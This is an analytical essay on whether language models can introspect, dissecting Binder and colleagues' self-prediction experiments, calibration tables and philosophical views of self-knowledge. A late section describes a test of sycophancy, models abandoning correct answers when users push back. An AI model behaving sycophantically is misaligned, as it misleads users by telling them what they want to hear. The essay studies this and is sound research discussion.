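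The argument for the extra condition is that everything a language model does depends on its internal states. When a model judges whether a film review is positive, it uses its internal representation of the review's sentiment, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting. Even if an experimenter defines the correct answer in terms of the model's activations, the model may be able to produce that answer by ordinary processing, without introspecting.

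*Can LLMs Introspect?* explains how second-order computation would differ by comparing it to reflection in programming languages. Ordinary programs compute with stored values, while reflective programs can also look up and use information about those values. For example, an ordinary till program might add each new price to a running total without having any information about the total as an item in its memory. A reflective version could look up that it has a variable called "total" that can hold only whole numbers, and work out that it will lose the pence. In self-simulation, M1's later layers use "Togo" as the ordinary till program uses its total. They need its spelling, which they can get without representing "Togo" as the answer M1 is about to give.

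We cannot tell from a report's accuracy which kind of processing produced it. The paper gives the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. If tampering usually makes activations larger, the rule will detect tampering reliably, but like a thermostat, it does not monitor itself. Taking internal states as input does not make a computation a self-monitor either, because every layer of the network does that.

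The paper suggests what stronger evidence would look like. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to different kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Researchers should also be able to separate it from the cue that usually triggers it. For self-prediction, one could look for a state that means "I am about to answer Togo". It should have counterparts for other answers, affect what M1 does next, and be absent when M1 merely reads that someone else answered "Togo". As the paper acknowledges, no one has a direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

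The second-order condition also depends on which theory of introspection one accepts. Some philosophers, such as David Armstrong, compare introspection to perception, with an inner sense that scans the mind. Others, such as David Rosenthal, explain it through higher-order thoughts about one's mental states. The condition comes from these views. Peter Carruthers instead holds that people interpret themselves with the same kind of inference they use on others, and Byrne holds that they learn about their minds by considering the world. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the requirements of views like these last two are easier to meet, and criticizes the stronger claim that models have a dedicated ability to inspect their own states.

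### A calculator, a twin and a trolley

A calculator that gives the second digit of 9 × 4 computes 36 and returns 6, which are the same two steps as in self-simulation. Binder and colleagues use this digit as an example of a fact that is *not* introspective, because many models would report the same answer. The other definitions also exclude the calculator's answer, because any other calculator can produce it with the same amount of computation, and the calculator has no representation of its own processing.

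Now suppose a fault makes the calculator return 38 for 9 × 4, along with other wrong results that follow no obvious pattern. When asked for the second digit of its answer, it returns 8. A stronger machine with a long list of its past results might still predict 6. By Binder and colleagues' criterion, the faulty calculator has introspective access to its result and the working one does not, although both go through the same steps. The fault has made the answer harder for others to predict. M1's answer is also hard for others to predict, because no fact about geography makes "Togo" the correct country after Fiji.

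The twin is a copy of M1 with identical weights, running on another machine. Asked the same hypothetical question, it will answer "o" whenever M1 does, apart from numerical noise. The twin doesn't matter under a literal reading of Binder and colleagues' criterion, because it isn't stronger than M1. But it is a serious problem if the aim is to find facts that only M1 can report, because it can report all of them too. M1 also doesn't count as introspecting under Song and colleagues' definition, because the twin is an outsider that is equally reliable and uses the same amount of computation.

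Many philosophers hold that introspection can only be about one's own mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on introspection formulates this condition, a process that generates knowledge of other minds in a similar manner is not introspection. The entry mentions disputed cases from science fiction, such as two people whose brains are wired together. The twin is a simpler case because no information passes between it and M1. The twin predicts M1 correctly only because the two work in the same way. People also predict others by imagining what they themselves would do, and their success depends on how similar the other person is to them.

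One could reply that the twin is M1, because "M1" refers to the weights and not to a particular machine. This is reasonable and fits the experiment, in which M1 makes the prediction in one conversation and gives the response in another. Self-prediction is always one run of the weights predicting another. But on this reply, anyone who has the weights has privileged access, and anyone could have the weights of an open-weight model such as Llama.

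The trolley case is more favorable to self-simulation. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander could pull a lever to divert it to a track where it would kill one. A person who wants to know what they would do can imagine standing at the lever. In the forum discussion, a coauthor of the self-prediction paper gave this as an example of learning about your own values by simulating yourself. A person who imagines pulling the lever may discover that they care more about consequences than they had thought.

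Researchers can check such predictions against behaviour, much as they can check M1's. Binder and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which Dries Bostyn and others asked people how they would act in a moral dilemma, then confronted them with a real version one to two weeks later. The comparison is cleaner with a language model, because a person may remember the earlier answer, while M1 has no memory of the other conversation.

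The person passes the criterion of Binder and colleagues if even a perceptive observer who knew their history would predict them less well. They would probably also pass the definition of Song and colleagues, because an outsider cannot put a copy of them in front of a trolley and watch what it does. M1 uses much the same procedure but fails that definition when outsiders can run it. If the company that hosts M1 withdrew public access, M1's self-predictions would become privileged relative to most outsiders without any change in M1. This dependence on access is fine for deciding when a self-report is worth having, but it means the definition can't be used to sort mechanisms into introspective and non-introspective ones.

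Imagining the trolley does not meet the second-order condition by itself either, because the person is thinking about a lever and six people. They would normally then form a belief about themselves, such as "I would pull it", whereas M1 might go straight from "Togo" to "o" without a comparable step.

### Self-knowledge or thinking about countries

The best philosophical support for counting self-simulation as self-knowledge comes from Byrne's account of belief. A review of his book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives its central rule as "If p, believe that you believe that p". To find out whether I believe it will rain, I look at the sky. If I conclude that it will rain, I can add that I believe it will. Even if I am wrong about the rain, I am right about my belief, because concluding that it will rain involves believing it. The same rule would often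 give the wrong result for a stranger, since my conclusion about the weather is poor evidence of theirs. The method is therefore reliable only for my own beliefs, even though it involves looking outwards. *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* argues that this kind of "transparent" account can and must be extended from beliefs to mental states in general.

M1 could be doing something similar. To report what it would say after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", it works out which country comes next. On this view, self-knowledge normally works this way, so it is no objection that M1 has merely thought about countries. In the forum discussion, the author who proposed the trolley example made a related argument, that M1's statements match its behaviour and some of them are informative about M1. Knowing what M1 would name as the capital of France reveals little about it, but knowing whether it would recommend charging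 customers a subscription fee may reveal something about its values. He was willing to call even a minimal strategy introspective if it produced such statements.

The opposing case starts from the same comparison with Byrne's rule, which ends in a belief about oneself. A person who follows the rule moves from "it will rain" to "I believe it will rain". M1 could give the correct letter by moving from "Togo" to "I would say Togo" to "o", or by skipping the middle step. Both routes give the same letter, which is all the test scores. If M1 skips the middle step, its answer is true of M1 even though M1 has not represented anything about itself. Another commenter compared this to fitting a linear and a logistic regression to each half of a dataset. The two linear models may agree with each other more than with the logistic ones, but nobody would call linear regression introspective because it predicts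 its own results well.

Some philosophers also deny that the transparent method explains privileged access in people. Gertler (2011), in *Self-knowledge and the transparency of belief*, argues that considering whether something is true may create a new belief instead of revealing an existing one. For self-prediction, this is a problem only when the hypothetical question leads M1 to a different answer than the direct prompt would. If both lead to "Togo", it doesn't matter that M1 produced the answer afresh.

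The case for self-knowledge seems fairly strong when M1 predicts whether it would choose the wealth-seeking option, and weak when it predicts the second letter of a country it would name. In both cases, though, everything M1 learns about itself by self-simulation comes from the response it would give, so someone who ran M1 and read that response would learn the same thing.

### Access beyond the output

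Self-simulation thus counts as privileged access under Binder and colleagues' definition. It is a rival explanation to privileged access under Song and colleagues' definition if outsiders may run the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* holds that self-simulation provides privileged access but falls short of introspection. We would learn nothing new about M1 by arguing over which definition is correct.

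The narrower term *access beyond the output* avoids the ambiguity. A model has it if its report contains information about its internal states that nobody could infer from the quoted prompt and the model's responses to it, even by sampling those responses many times. Suppose M1 could arrive at "Togo" either by selecting for African countries or by selecting for short names. Self-simulation computes g(M1(P)), which depends only on the response, so it would report "o" in both cases. A model with access beyond the output might be able to report which had happened. It might also detect that an experimenter had altered its activations without changing its answer.

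This requirement is stricter than beating M2, because self-simulation cannot meet it, but weaker than second-order computation. A model that followed the rule of reporting tampering whenever its activations grow too large would have access to more than its output, since activations can grow without changing the response, but it would still not represent its own states as such.

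## What the self-prediction advantage rules out and what it leaves open

Nobody in the experiment looked inside M1, so the claim that it has privileged access rests on an inference from accuracy scores. It has four steps:

1. M1 and M2 had the same evidence about M1's behaviour.
2. M1 predicted that behaviour better than M2 did.
3. So M1 used something besides that evidence.
4. What it used was access to its own internal states.

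Binder and colleagues argue that if models relied entirely on their training data, self-prediction should have no consistent advantage over cross-prediction. They found an advantage, which they say suggests privileged access.

They also argue that a model which learns about itself by introspection should predict itself better than another model can. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a model with this advantage is introspecting, which the conclusion requires. Similarly, rain makes a street wet, but a wet street is poor evidence of rain if a street-cleaning lorry has just driven past.

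Later surveys have repeated the inference. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) takes the result to suggest that M1 has internal information beyond what its behaviour provides, although it calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites the experiment for a more specific hypothesis, that a model can access internal variables and intermediate computations which outsiders cannot reliably recover from its behaviour. Self-simulation would easily fit the first description, because an unspoken "Togo" is internal information. It fits the second less well, because an outsider can recover "Togo" by running M1 and reading its response.

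### What steps 1 to 3 rule out

The first three steps give good reason to think that M1 did not get its answers only from the 30,000 records, because M2 trained on as many and its accuracy leveled off well below M1's.

The results also count against the idea that M1 was describing a generic AI assistant. GPT-4o presumably knows as much as Llama about how a typical assistant would continue a list of animals, so that knowledge should have helped both models. Llama's self-predictions contained information specific to Llama. In the forum discussion of the paper, a co-author said the team mainly wanted to show introspection as they had defined it, and was not claiming that the models did anything very sophisticated or self-aware.

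Step 3 also assumes that two predictors relying only on the same records would do about equally well. Training pairs of models in both directions accounts for differences in general ability, but each model's own behaviour might still be easier for it to learn. Suppose M1's layers already distinguish the lists that lead it to "Togo" from those that lead it to "Mali". Finetuning then only has to connect this distinction to the letters "o" and "a", while GPT-4o may have to build the distinction from examples. Both models would be learning from the records, but M1 would learn more from each one. Step 3 would still be true, because M1's existing distinction is something besides the records, but it is much more modest than an ability to inspect itself.

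Step 3 also depends on the comparison with M2, because a model can get better at predicting itself from its training examples alone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. One question was whether renaming two parameters in a short piece of code would change a model's incorrect description of it. The trained models did substantially better than untrained ones, even on prompts from an unfamiliar source. But they may have learned which kinds of edit usually matter, so the improvement alone doesn't support step 3. Karvonen and colleagues call the task "self-explanation" but say they don't mean to imply introspection or privileged access.

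### Why step 4 does not follow

We would have to exclude everything else that M1 has and M2 lacks before concluding that the "something besides the records" is M1's access to its own states. The obvious alternative is M1's weights. M1 processes all text by running it through its weights, so it would run the quoted prompt through them even if it had no way of monitoring itself.

Binder and colleagues often write as if a self-report could have only two possible sources. For instance, they say that for us to take a model's statements about suffering seriously, the model would have to answer from knowledge of its internal states and not because its training data implies certain answers. Self-simulation doesn't fit either description well. The records don't imply "o", and M1 can produce "o" without knowing anything about its states as such. Binder and colleagues do discuss self-simulation, but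 as a way introspection might work.

The difference matters because "Looking Inward" suggests that introspective models could one day report their goals, or internal states that bear on whether they deserve moral consideration. If M1 predicts itself by working out its response, more training of this kind may only make it better at working out responses. M1 could then predict what it would say if asked whether it is suffering, but we could learn that by asking it. A commenter in the forum discussion objected similarly that trusting such reports would require evidence that the model can predict both its internal process and its external behaviour.

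Researchers have drawn the same inference from experiments on explanation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models explained their own behaviour, and models from other families explained it from inputs and outputs alone. Separate predictor models then used the explanations to predict what the original model would do. They predicted better with the model's own explanations, even when the outside explainers were stronger. Some of the models had written out reasoning that could have given them an advantage, but the effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 models, which had not written out any reasoning. The paper interprets this as evidence of an introspection effect. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) finetuned various models to explain a target model and found that the target explained itself best, even compared with more capable models.

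*Can LLMs Introspect?* offers a less exciting explanation for findings of the second sort. A model already works with its own internal representations, whereas a different model must first learn how those representations correspond to its own. The advantage therefore follows from the architecture and doesn't require a separate kind of processing. This seems a sound objection to step 4. It doesn't make a model's explanations of itself any less useful, since it only concerns why they are good.

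### A calculation without self-monitoring

A small calculation can show that the published gap doesn't require self-monitoring. It is an illustration and does not come from Binder and colleagues.

Suppose each predictor works in two steps. It first arrives at an internal answer to the quoted prompt, and this answer matches the target model's response with probability q. It then works out the requested property of that answer, and does so correctly with probability r.

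It can also be right by luck. If its internal answer is wrong, that answer may still have the right property, as when "Honduras" and "Togo" share the second letter "o". Call the probability of this c. If the second step fails, the predictor guesses, and its guess is right with probability b. Then:

Accuracy = r[q + (1 − q)c] + (1 − r)b

Now let r = 0.5, c = 0.1 and b = 0.15 for both predictors, and let only q differ between them.

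| | M1 (Llama predicting Llama) | M2 (GPT-4o predicting Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability q that the internal answer matches | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Both steps succeed | 40.0% | 21.5% |
| Wrong internal answer, right property | 1.0% | 2.85% |
| Second step fails, lucky guess | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Total accuracy | 48.5% | 31.85% |
| Accuracy in the experiment | 48.5% | 31.8% |

The gap between the predictors is r(1 − c) times the difference in q, or 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.37, about 16.7 percentage points. M2's internal answer matches Llama's response fairly often because models often agree and because M2 has learned some of Llama's habits. M1's matches more often because M1 has the weights that produce the response, but it doesn't always match, because a hypothetical question changes the context and leaves fewer layers for finding the answer. The formula has no term for M1 monitoring itself or representing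 "Togo" as its own answer.

These parameter values are chosen to fit the two accuracies, and nobody has measured them. With five adjustable numbers and only two results to match, a good fit is easy to get. If r is 0.6 instead of 0.5, for example, q-values of 0.68 and 0.37 give accuracies of 48.7% and 32.0%. The formula also averages over very different properties, since a wrong answer will match the right one on a yes-or-no property far more often than on a particular letter. The fit therefore shows only that two steps without self-monitoring could produce the gap. The formula would fit equally well if M1 reached a q of 0.8 by inspecting itself, because q measures how often the internal answer matches, not how the predictor arrived at it.

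The same formula shows why the lack of an advantage would be hard to interpret. Suppose a weak model reaches its own response with q = 0.8 but manages the second step with only r = 0.3. Its accuracy is 35.1%. A stronger model with q = 0.5 and r = 0.5 predicts the weak model with 35.0% accuracy. The advantage almost disappears, although the weak model is much better at arriving at its own response. This may be roughly what happened with GPT-3.5, which could reproduce its responses fairly well but had trouble extracting properties from them.

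### Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well

A result supports one hypothesis over another to the extent that it was more probable under the first than under the second. According to Bayes' theorem, we should multiply our prior odds by the ratio of those probabilities. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change.

There are at least three hypotheses about M1:

- It learned only from the records.
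- It simulates its response and reads off the property.
- It has access beyond the output, meaning that it can report something about its internal states that its responses don't reveal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three hypotheses are equally probable at first, and that a consistent advantage in both directions has a 5% chance of appearing if models learn only from records and an 80% chance under each of the other two. After seeing the advantage, we should give the records hypothesis a probability of about 3% and each of the others about 48%.

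The experiment is evidence for access beyond the output in the sense that it raises that hypothesis's probability from 33% to 48%. But it raises the probability of self-simulation by the same amount, so the odds between the two are still even. Someone who began by thinking self-simulation ten times as probable as access beyond the output should still think so. Repeating the experiment with more models would make the records hypothesis even less credible, but it wouldn't change the odds between the other two.

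There is some reason to favour self-simulation before considering the experiment's results. It requires only that M1 compute a response to a prompt, which it does all the time, and then take a further step without writing anything down. Access beyond the output requires some additional way of getting information about M1's processing into its report. The results do not strengthen this argument.

M1's accuracy of about 50% doesn't distinguish introspection from self-simulation. A commenter in the forum discussion thought that a model with real introspective access would notice during training that the correct answers always matched what was going on inside it, and would then score extremely high, so such a low score would count against introspection. But a perfect self-simulator would also score close to 100%. The low accuracy shows that something limits M1, and difficulty extracting the property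 would limit it on either hypothesis.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* describes similar problems in psychology. People tend to be more confident when they are right, but the evidence that leads them to the right answer may also make them confident, without any separate process that monitors the decision. Psychologists therefore look for cases where accounts with and without such monitoring make different predictions. Some experimenters took animal behaviour, such as how rhesus monkeys performed in memory tests, as a sign that animals monitor their own uncertainty, but critics explained the same behaviour without monitoring. According to the paper, progress in that debate required evidence from the brain as well as from behaviour. Language models should be easier to study because researchers with the weights can observe every internal computation, although they still have to work out what those computations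 mean.

### Whether M1 and M2 really had the same evidence

Step 1 is only approximately true, because M2 had samples of M1's behaviour instead of M1's full training data. The team assumed that the samples would be about as useful.

This assumption could fail in a way that matters for the paper's claim. Llama's tendency to say "Togo" after "Laos, Peru, Fiji" must come partly from its original training text, perhaps because Togo often follows Fiji in lists there. Someone with the whole text might then be able to predict the answer, which would make it derivable from the training data and so not introspective by the paper's definition. M1 would still beat an M2 that had only the records. The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the training text wouldn't help predict the answer.

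M2's accuracy levelled off, which shows that M2 gained little from more records of the same kind. M2 might still have improved with the original text, which would be a different kind of evidence, so the plateau does not settle the question.

Binder and colleagues had practical reasons for using samples. In discussing whether outsiders could predict what a frontier model knows, they note that its training data is vast and varied, and that training a new frontier model on all of it is often infeasible. These constraints don't show that the samples were an adequate substitute.

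Even the shared records may have been more useful to M1. Many of them pair a hypothetical question with a single letter or a yes or no. For example, a record might ask for the second letter of the country M1 would name and give the answer "o". If M1 already computes "Togo", it can learn from the record to give that word's second letter. If M2 computes "Honduras", the same answer wrongly suggests that its country is correct. If M2 computes "Mali", the "o" shows that something is wrong but not which country M1 chose. Other records ask for the first word, which helps M2 by revealing the country. M2 might learn more from M1's direct responses, which would always show the whole answer.

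Training M2 on everything that M1 learned from would create another problem. If M2 also had the same architecture and was trained in the same way, it would be very similar to M1, and if its training used the same random choices too, the two models would have nearly the same weights. M2 would then predict M1 about as well as M1 does, but largely because of that similarity, so we couldn't conclude that the training text alone was enough to make the prediction.

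The unequal evidence therefore weakens step 3 somewhat, but it doesn't help step 4. M1 retains what it learned from its original training text in its weights, so saying that M1 had more evidence than M2 largely amounts to saying that M1 had M1's weights.

### The comparison with regression

The commenter who compared self-prediction to regression made a similar point. Regression fits a formula to data. Suppose we have records of how many hours students studied and whether they passed an exam, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. Linear regression fits a straight line to these records, while logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1.

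We split the records at random into two halves and fit both kinds of model to each half. For a student who studied extraordinarily many hours, the two linear models might predict 1.20 and 1.25, and the two logistic models 0.98 and 0.99. The best predictor of one linear model is the other linear model, because both turn hours into predictions in a similar way. Neither has any information about the other or any access to itself.

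The comparison is a good counterexample to step 4. If anything, the case against step 4 is stronger for M1, because M1 makes its predictions with the same weights that produce its responses, whereas the two linear models have different coefficients.

The comparison with linear models is less convincing as an argument that the result was obvious. One of the paper's authors replied that models show little of this advantage before finetuning. Two linear models would agree without any training in self-prediction.

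The reply is right that a regression model outputs its prediction directly, while M1 has to use an answer it hasn't written. In the formula above, the comparison explains why q is higher for M1 than for M2, but it doesn't explain r, the ability to extract a property from the unwritten answer. An untrained model might have a high q and still predict itself badly because r is low or because it refuses the question. So finetuning may have taught M1 something worth studying, even if it isn't introspection.

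### Better self-prediction without self-awareness

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, considers the result of Binder and colleagues alongside research suggesting that models predict similar models better in general. He concludes that models do model themselves better than they model others, because they have privileged access to their own "learned abstractions", the concepts and distinctions acquired in training. But he doesn't think the results show that models use any explicit awareness of how they process information.

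Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, accepts the term "privileged access" but rejects the stronger reading of step 4. M1 can use its abstractions to complete a list of countries without having any information about those abstractions. He considers it "not unreasonable" to call self-prediction introspection, but he prefers "self-modeling", "self-knowledge" or "self-simulation" because M1 reports how it would respond in a given situation. He would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

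He also requires that a model register something about its own state before reporting on that state. In his example, an experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and stimulates neurons that make it likely to say "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then say "love" because the stimulation makes this the most likely next word. The sentence is accurate, but the model need not have recognised anything about its state before completing it.

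Lindsey tries to make this less likely in his own experiments, where he plants concepts in a model's activations. He asks, for example, whether the model notices an unexpected thought, and to say yes, the model has to do more than name the concept.

Self-prediction also involves a further step, but getting from "Togo" to "o" requires only knowing how the word is spelled. Asking for a letter instead of the whole word makes the task harder but no more about M1's state.

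Self-simulation and self-monitoring may not be the only explanations for M1's advantage. Lindsey cites earlier research he and others did on how a model tells whether it knows of a person or thing. The mechanism appeared to be separate from those that retrieve the information itself. A model can evidently have a specialised circuit that gives correct answers about its own knowledge without inspecting that knowledge. M1 might have similar circuits for some of its habits, such as a preference for certain countries. M2 would lack these circuits, so they would also give M1 an advantage.

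## Whether calibration and changed behaviour settle the matter

Besides M1's accuracy, Binder and colleagues cite two other findings as evidence. M1's predictions roughly match how often it gives each answer, and they change when further finetuning changes its behaviour. These findings do little to favour access beyond the output over self-simulation, because the two hypotheses mostly predict the same results. M1 had no advantage at predicting whether a model would back down when challenged, and that result may be more informative.

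### Predicting how often, as well as what

At temperature 1, a model's responses to the same prompt vary. In an example from Binder and colleagues, a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character of its response is therefore "a" in 70% of cases and "e" in 30%. If the model is perfectly calibrated, it will answer "a" 70% of the time when asked what the second character of its response would be. Calibration here means that the model's predictions match its own behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct.

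The team tested this on 1,000 held-out prompts, sampling 20 times per prompt at temperature 1. For each prompt, they calculated what share of the direct responses had each value of the property, such as "a" as the second character. They sorted these shares into bins and compared the average share in each bin with the average share of predictions that named the same value. The mean absolute deviation (MAD) is the average gap across the bins, in percentage points. If the letters in one bin average 70% of direct responses but only 55% of predictions, that bin's gap is 15 points.

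For Llama 70B, on the second character of its continuations of animal sequences, the MAD was 23.0 before training, 8.7 after self-prediction training, and 21.3 after cross-prediction training, hardly better than with no training. A caption describes the cross-trained models as Llama predicting GPT-4o "and vice versa", so it is unclear which model's behaviour the 21.3 refers to.

The results for other properties were less uniform:

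| Behaviour property | GPT-4o untrained | GPT-4o cross-trained | GPT-4o self-trained | Llama untrained | Llama cross-trained | Llama self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 20.6 | 22.7 | 6.2 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 3.1 |
| Second character | 18.3 | 20.9 | 12.5 | 23.0 | 21.3 | 8.7 |
| Ethical stance | 45.6 | 42.4 | 6.9 | 24.8 | 19.5 | 25.3 |
| Among named options | 26.4 | 18.0 | 11.9 | 14.0 | 17.0 | 12.9 |

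After self-prediction training, GPT-4o was better calibrated on all four properties. Llama improved greatly on words and letters but hardly at all on named options, and on ethical stance it did worse than the cross-trained model.

The scores also leave out some errors, because the team averaged within bins before measuring the gaps. Suppose "a" makes up 70% of the responses to each of two prompts, and M1 predicts "a" every time for one prompt and 40% of the time for the other. The average prediction is 70%, so the gap is zero, even though both predictions are 30 points off.

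### Where the 70% could come from

Binder and colleagues consider the calibration surprising because the training examples contained only each prompt's temperature-0 response. In the animal example, the training answer would always be "a", with nothing to indicate that "e" was also possible. They argue that a calibrated model must therefore be using information about itself that was not in its training data.

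This seems right, and the argument can be made slightly stronger. A model that had learned its training task perfectly would answer "a" every time and be miscalibrated by 30 points. Finetuning rewarded overconfidence, so the 70% probably comes from the way M1 arrives at its answer. M2 has no comparable source. Its split between "a" and "e" reflects its own uncertainty about M1's usual response, and that uncertainty needn't match how much M1's responses vary.

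Self-simulation can produce the 70%, but only if M1 simulates more than one response. Temperature affects only the final choice of a token, so if the middle layers settled on "cat" alone, M1 would answer "a" nearly every time. Suppose instead that they carry all three animals at once, with "cat" the strongest and "bat" the weakest. The later layers convert each animal into its second letter, so "a" gets support from both "cat" and "bat", while "e" gets support only from "bear". If the conversion keeps the proportions, the probability of answering "a" is

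P(a) = P(cat) + P(bat) = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

and 20 samples will contain about 14 "a"s and 6 "e"s. The number 0.7 need not appear anywhere in the model as a fact about itself. When M1 answers the animal prompt directly, it says "cat" 60% of the time without representing that it does so, and the hypothetical question adds only the step from animals to letters.

The conversion may not keep the proportions. If it strengthens the leading candidate, M1 might answer "a" 90% of the time. The errors in the table are consistent with this kind of distortion but don't show that it occurred.

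Binder and colleagues similarly conclude that M1 may simulate the distribution of its possible responses and not just the most likely one. They add that M1 is well calibrated for its second and third most common behaviours. On second characters, GPT-4o's MAD was 22.1 for its most common behaviour, 4.5 for its second and 3.8 for its third. The two low figures are less impressive than they look, because the second most common behaviour can account for at most half of the responses and the third for at most a third, which tends to keep the gaps small.

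### The black-box analogy

In the forum discussion, a commenter proposed asking the model for its three most likely next countries, or for the probability of each. One of the paper's authors replied by pointing to the calibration results. The commenter said these changed his opinion a bit, but that answering many times with the right frequencies was still different from describing the distribution in one answer.

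He compared M1 to a black box that returns an unpredictable whole number each time it runs. You can find out how often the last digit is 7 by running the box many times, without knowing anything about how it works. To say how often without repeated runs, you have to know something about the box.

An author replied that, in related work, researchers had trained models to state how confident they were of answering a factual question correctly, for example "54%". That distribution has only two outcomes, right and wrong, but he thought that training models to state a distribution over several answers should work too. He knew of little research on whether a model has a clear advantage at predicting its own distribution, and described the results of Kadavath and colleagues as mixed but encouraging.

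The black-box analogy understates what M1 does. The box produces a number, and someone then reads its last digit. M1 has to convert animals to letters before any sampling, so it has to do this for a whole range of candidates. But the commenter was right that the experimenters did the counting. M1 gave one letter at a time, and they got "70%" by adding up its answers.

Even if M1 could state "70%" in a single answer, this would not show that it has access to anything beyond its output. In the preprint, Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might state its confidence through self-simulation, by computing a distribution over answers and converting the probabilities into words. An outsider could estimate the same distribution by sampling M1's responses.

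### Predictions that follow a change in behaviour

In their other main experiment, Binder and colleagues changed M1's behaviour and checked whether its predictions changed too. They took a GPT-4o already trained to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 direct responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, producing a model they call M<sub>C</sub>. They used another model's responses instead of random ones so that the new behaviour would remain sensible. None of the examples contained a hypothetical question.

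In their illustration, M1 continues "France, Japan, Portugal" with "Somalia", while M<sub>C</sub> continues it with "China". Asked for the second character of its response, M<sub>C</sub> should now answer "h". If it answers "o", it has described its old behaviour.

The team tested M<sub>C</sub> on new prompts for which its behaviour had changed. On average, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The conference version of the paper also gives results for Llama 70B:

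| Behaviour property | GPT-4o, matches old | GPT-4o, matches new | Llama, matches old | Llama, matches new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 22.5% | 43.6% | 12.6% | 47.7% |
| Second character | 23.7% | 33.8% | 17.8% | 21.4% |
| Third character | 18.3% | 24.9% | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Ethical stance | 24.0% | 76.0% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
| Among named options | 33.6% | 66.4% | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Reported average | 21.7% | 35.4% | 19.5% | 30.4% |

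In the ethical stance and named options rows, each model's old and new figures add up to 100%. These questions have only two possible answers, and the team used only prompts where the answer had changed, so every prediction that misses the new behaviour matches the old one. GPT-4o's 24.0% on ethical stance is therefore its error rate and isn't evidence that it retains information about its old behaviour. The reported averages are lower than the means of the five rows (about 49% for GPT-4o's new behaviour), so they presumably include other properties or weight the rows unequally.

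Finetuning can also make a model's responses less varied and so easier to guess. To check for this, the team rebalanced the test prompts so that always guessing the most common answer would work equally well for the old and new behaviour. Rebalancing hardly changed GPT-4o's averages, which were 36.3% for the new behaviour and 21.3% for the old.

These results count against the idea that M1 predicts itself from a stored description. Suppose self-prediction training had taught M1 such a description, including that it tends to continue lists of countries with African ones, and M1 used it to answer hypothetical questions. The examples from Claude would change how the model continued the lists but would not directly correct the description, so M<sub>C</sub> should have gone on predicting "Somalia".

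If M<sub>C</sub> simulates itself, its predictions about itself will follow its new behaviour. The weights that now produce "China" also process the country list when a hypothetical question quotes it. "China" replaces "Somalia" in the middle layers, the later layers extract "h", and M<sub>C</sub>'s beliefs about itself don't need a separate update. The predictions of a model that monitored its own states would also follow the change, so the experiment doesn't distinguish self-simulation from access beyond the output.

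The experiment's evidence against a stored description isn't conclusive either. Finetuning on Claude's responses could have altered the description along with the behaviour. Binder and colleagues argue that the new behaviour is unlikely to be fully predictable from the finetuning examples, and that another model trained on them would probably change in a different way. But the experiment had no cross-predictor, so they did not measure how well another model could have predicted M<sub>C</sub> from the same 1,000 examples.

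Llama's results on named options are harder to explain by self-simulation, since its predictions matched its old behaviour more than twice as often as its new behaviour. Perhaps many of these prompts were close calls, and the wording of the hypothetical question was enough to return Llama to its old answer. Llama may also have relied on something like a stored habit for this property. The published figures aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

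The team also noticed that training on more than 1,000 samples made models lose their ability to predict themselves. This makes sense if the ability depends partly on having learned to extract properties from an answer without stating it. Training on new direct responses automatically changes the answer that a model simulates, but gives it no practice at extracting properties. In early tests, mixing self-prediction examples into the finetuning reduced this decline, but the team left them out of the final experiment to keep it simple.

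### Predicting whether a model will back down

The preprint also describes a test in which M1 had no advantage. It concerns sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. A model answers a multiple-choice question, and the experimenter then asks whether it would change its answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model has to say yes or no immediately.

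After training on records of its own behaviour in such cases, Llama 70B predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy. GPT-4o, trained on the same behaviour, predicted Llama with 76.5% accuracy. The baseline was 50%. GPT-4o's near-chance scores on similar questions, mentioned earlier, came from versions that had not been trained specifically to predict this behaviour.

Since both models did much better than 50%, something in the questions must help to predict when Llama will abandon its answer. The simplest candidate is difficulty. Llama may keep its answer on easy questions and abandon it on hard ones, and GPT-4o can probably judge difficulty at least as well as Llama can. GPT-4o's success here suggests that there was a rule to learn, by the same reasoning that Binder and colleagues used against simple rules in the main experiment.

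The lack of an advantage also fits the limits of self-simulation. To simulate this case, Llama would have to represent the user's objection, compute its reply, and compare the new answer with its original one. The reply might begin with an apology and give its answer only several words later. If Llama can't do all this in one forward pass, it has to fall back on patterns in the records, which GPT-4o also has.

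Both explanations may be true. A rule would explain why both models beat the baseline, and the limits of self-simulation would explain why Llama did no better than GPT-4o. Llama might still have simulated its reply and reached a similar score by coincidence. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would help to check this, but the preprint reports only the accuracies. If the models' errors were independent, they would agree on about 63% of the questions, while two models following the same rule could agree on up to 98%.

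More recent research also suggests that models can get much of the way to answering such questions using general knowledge about AI assistants. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how often they would show various behaviours across nine evaluations. Even when the models saw the exact test items, the correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.24. It was 0.28 when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". Other models' answers about themselves predicted the target model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did.

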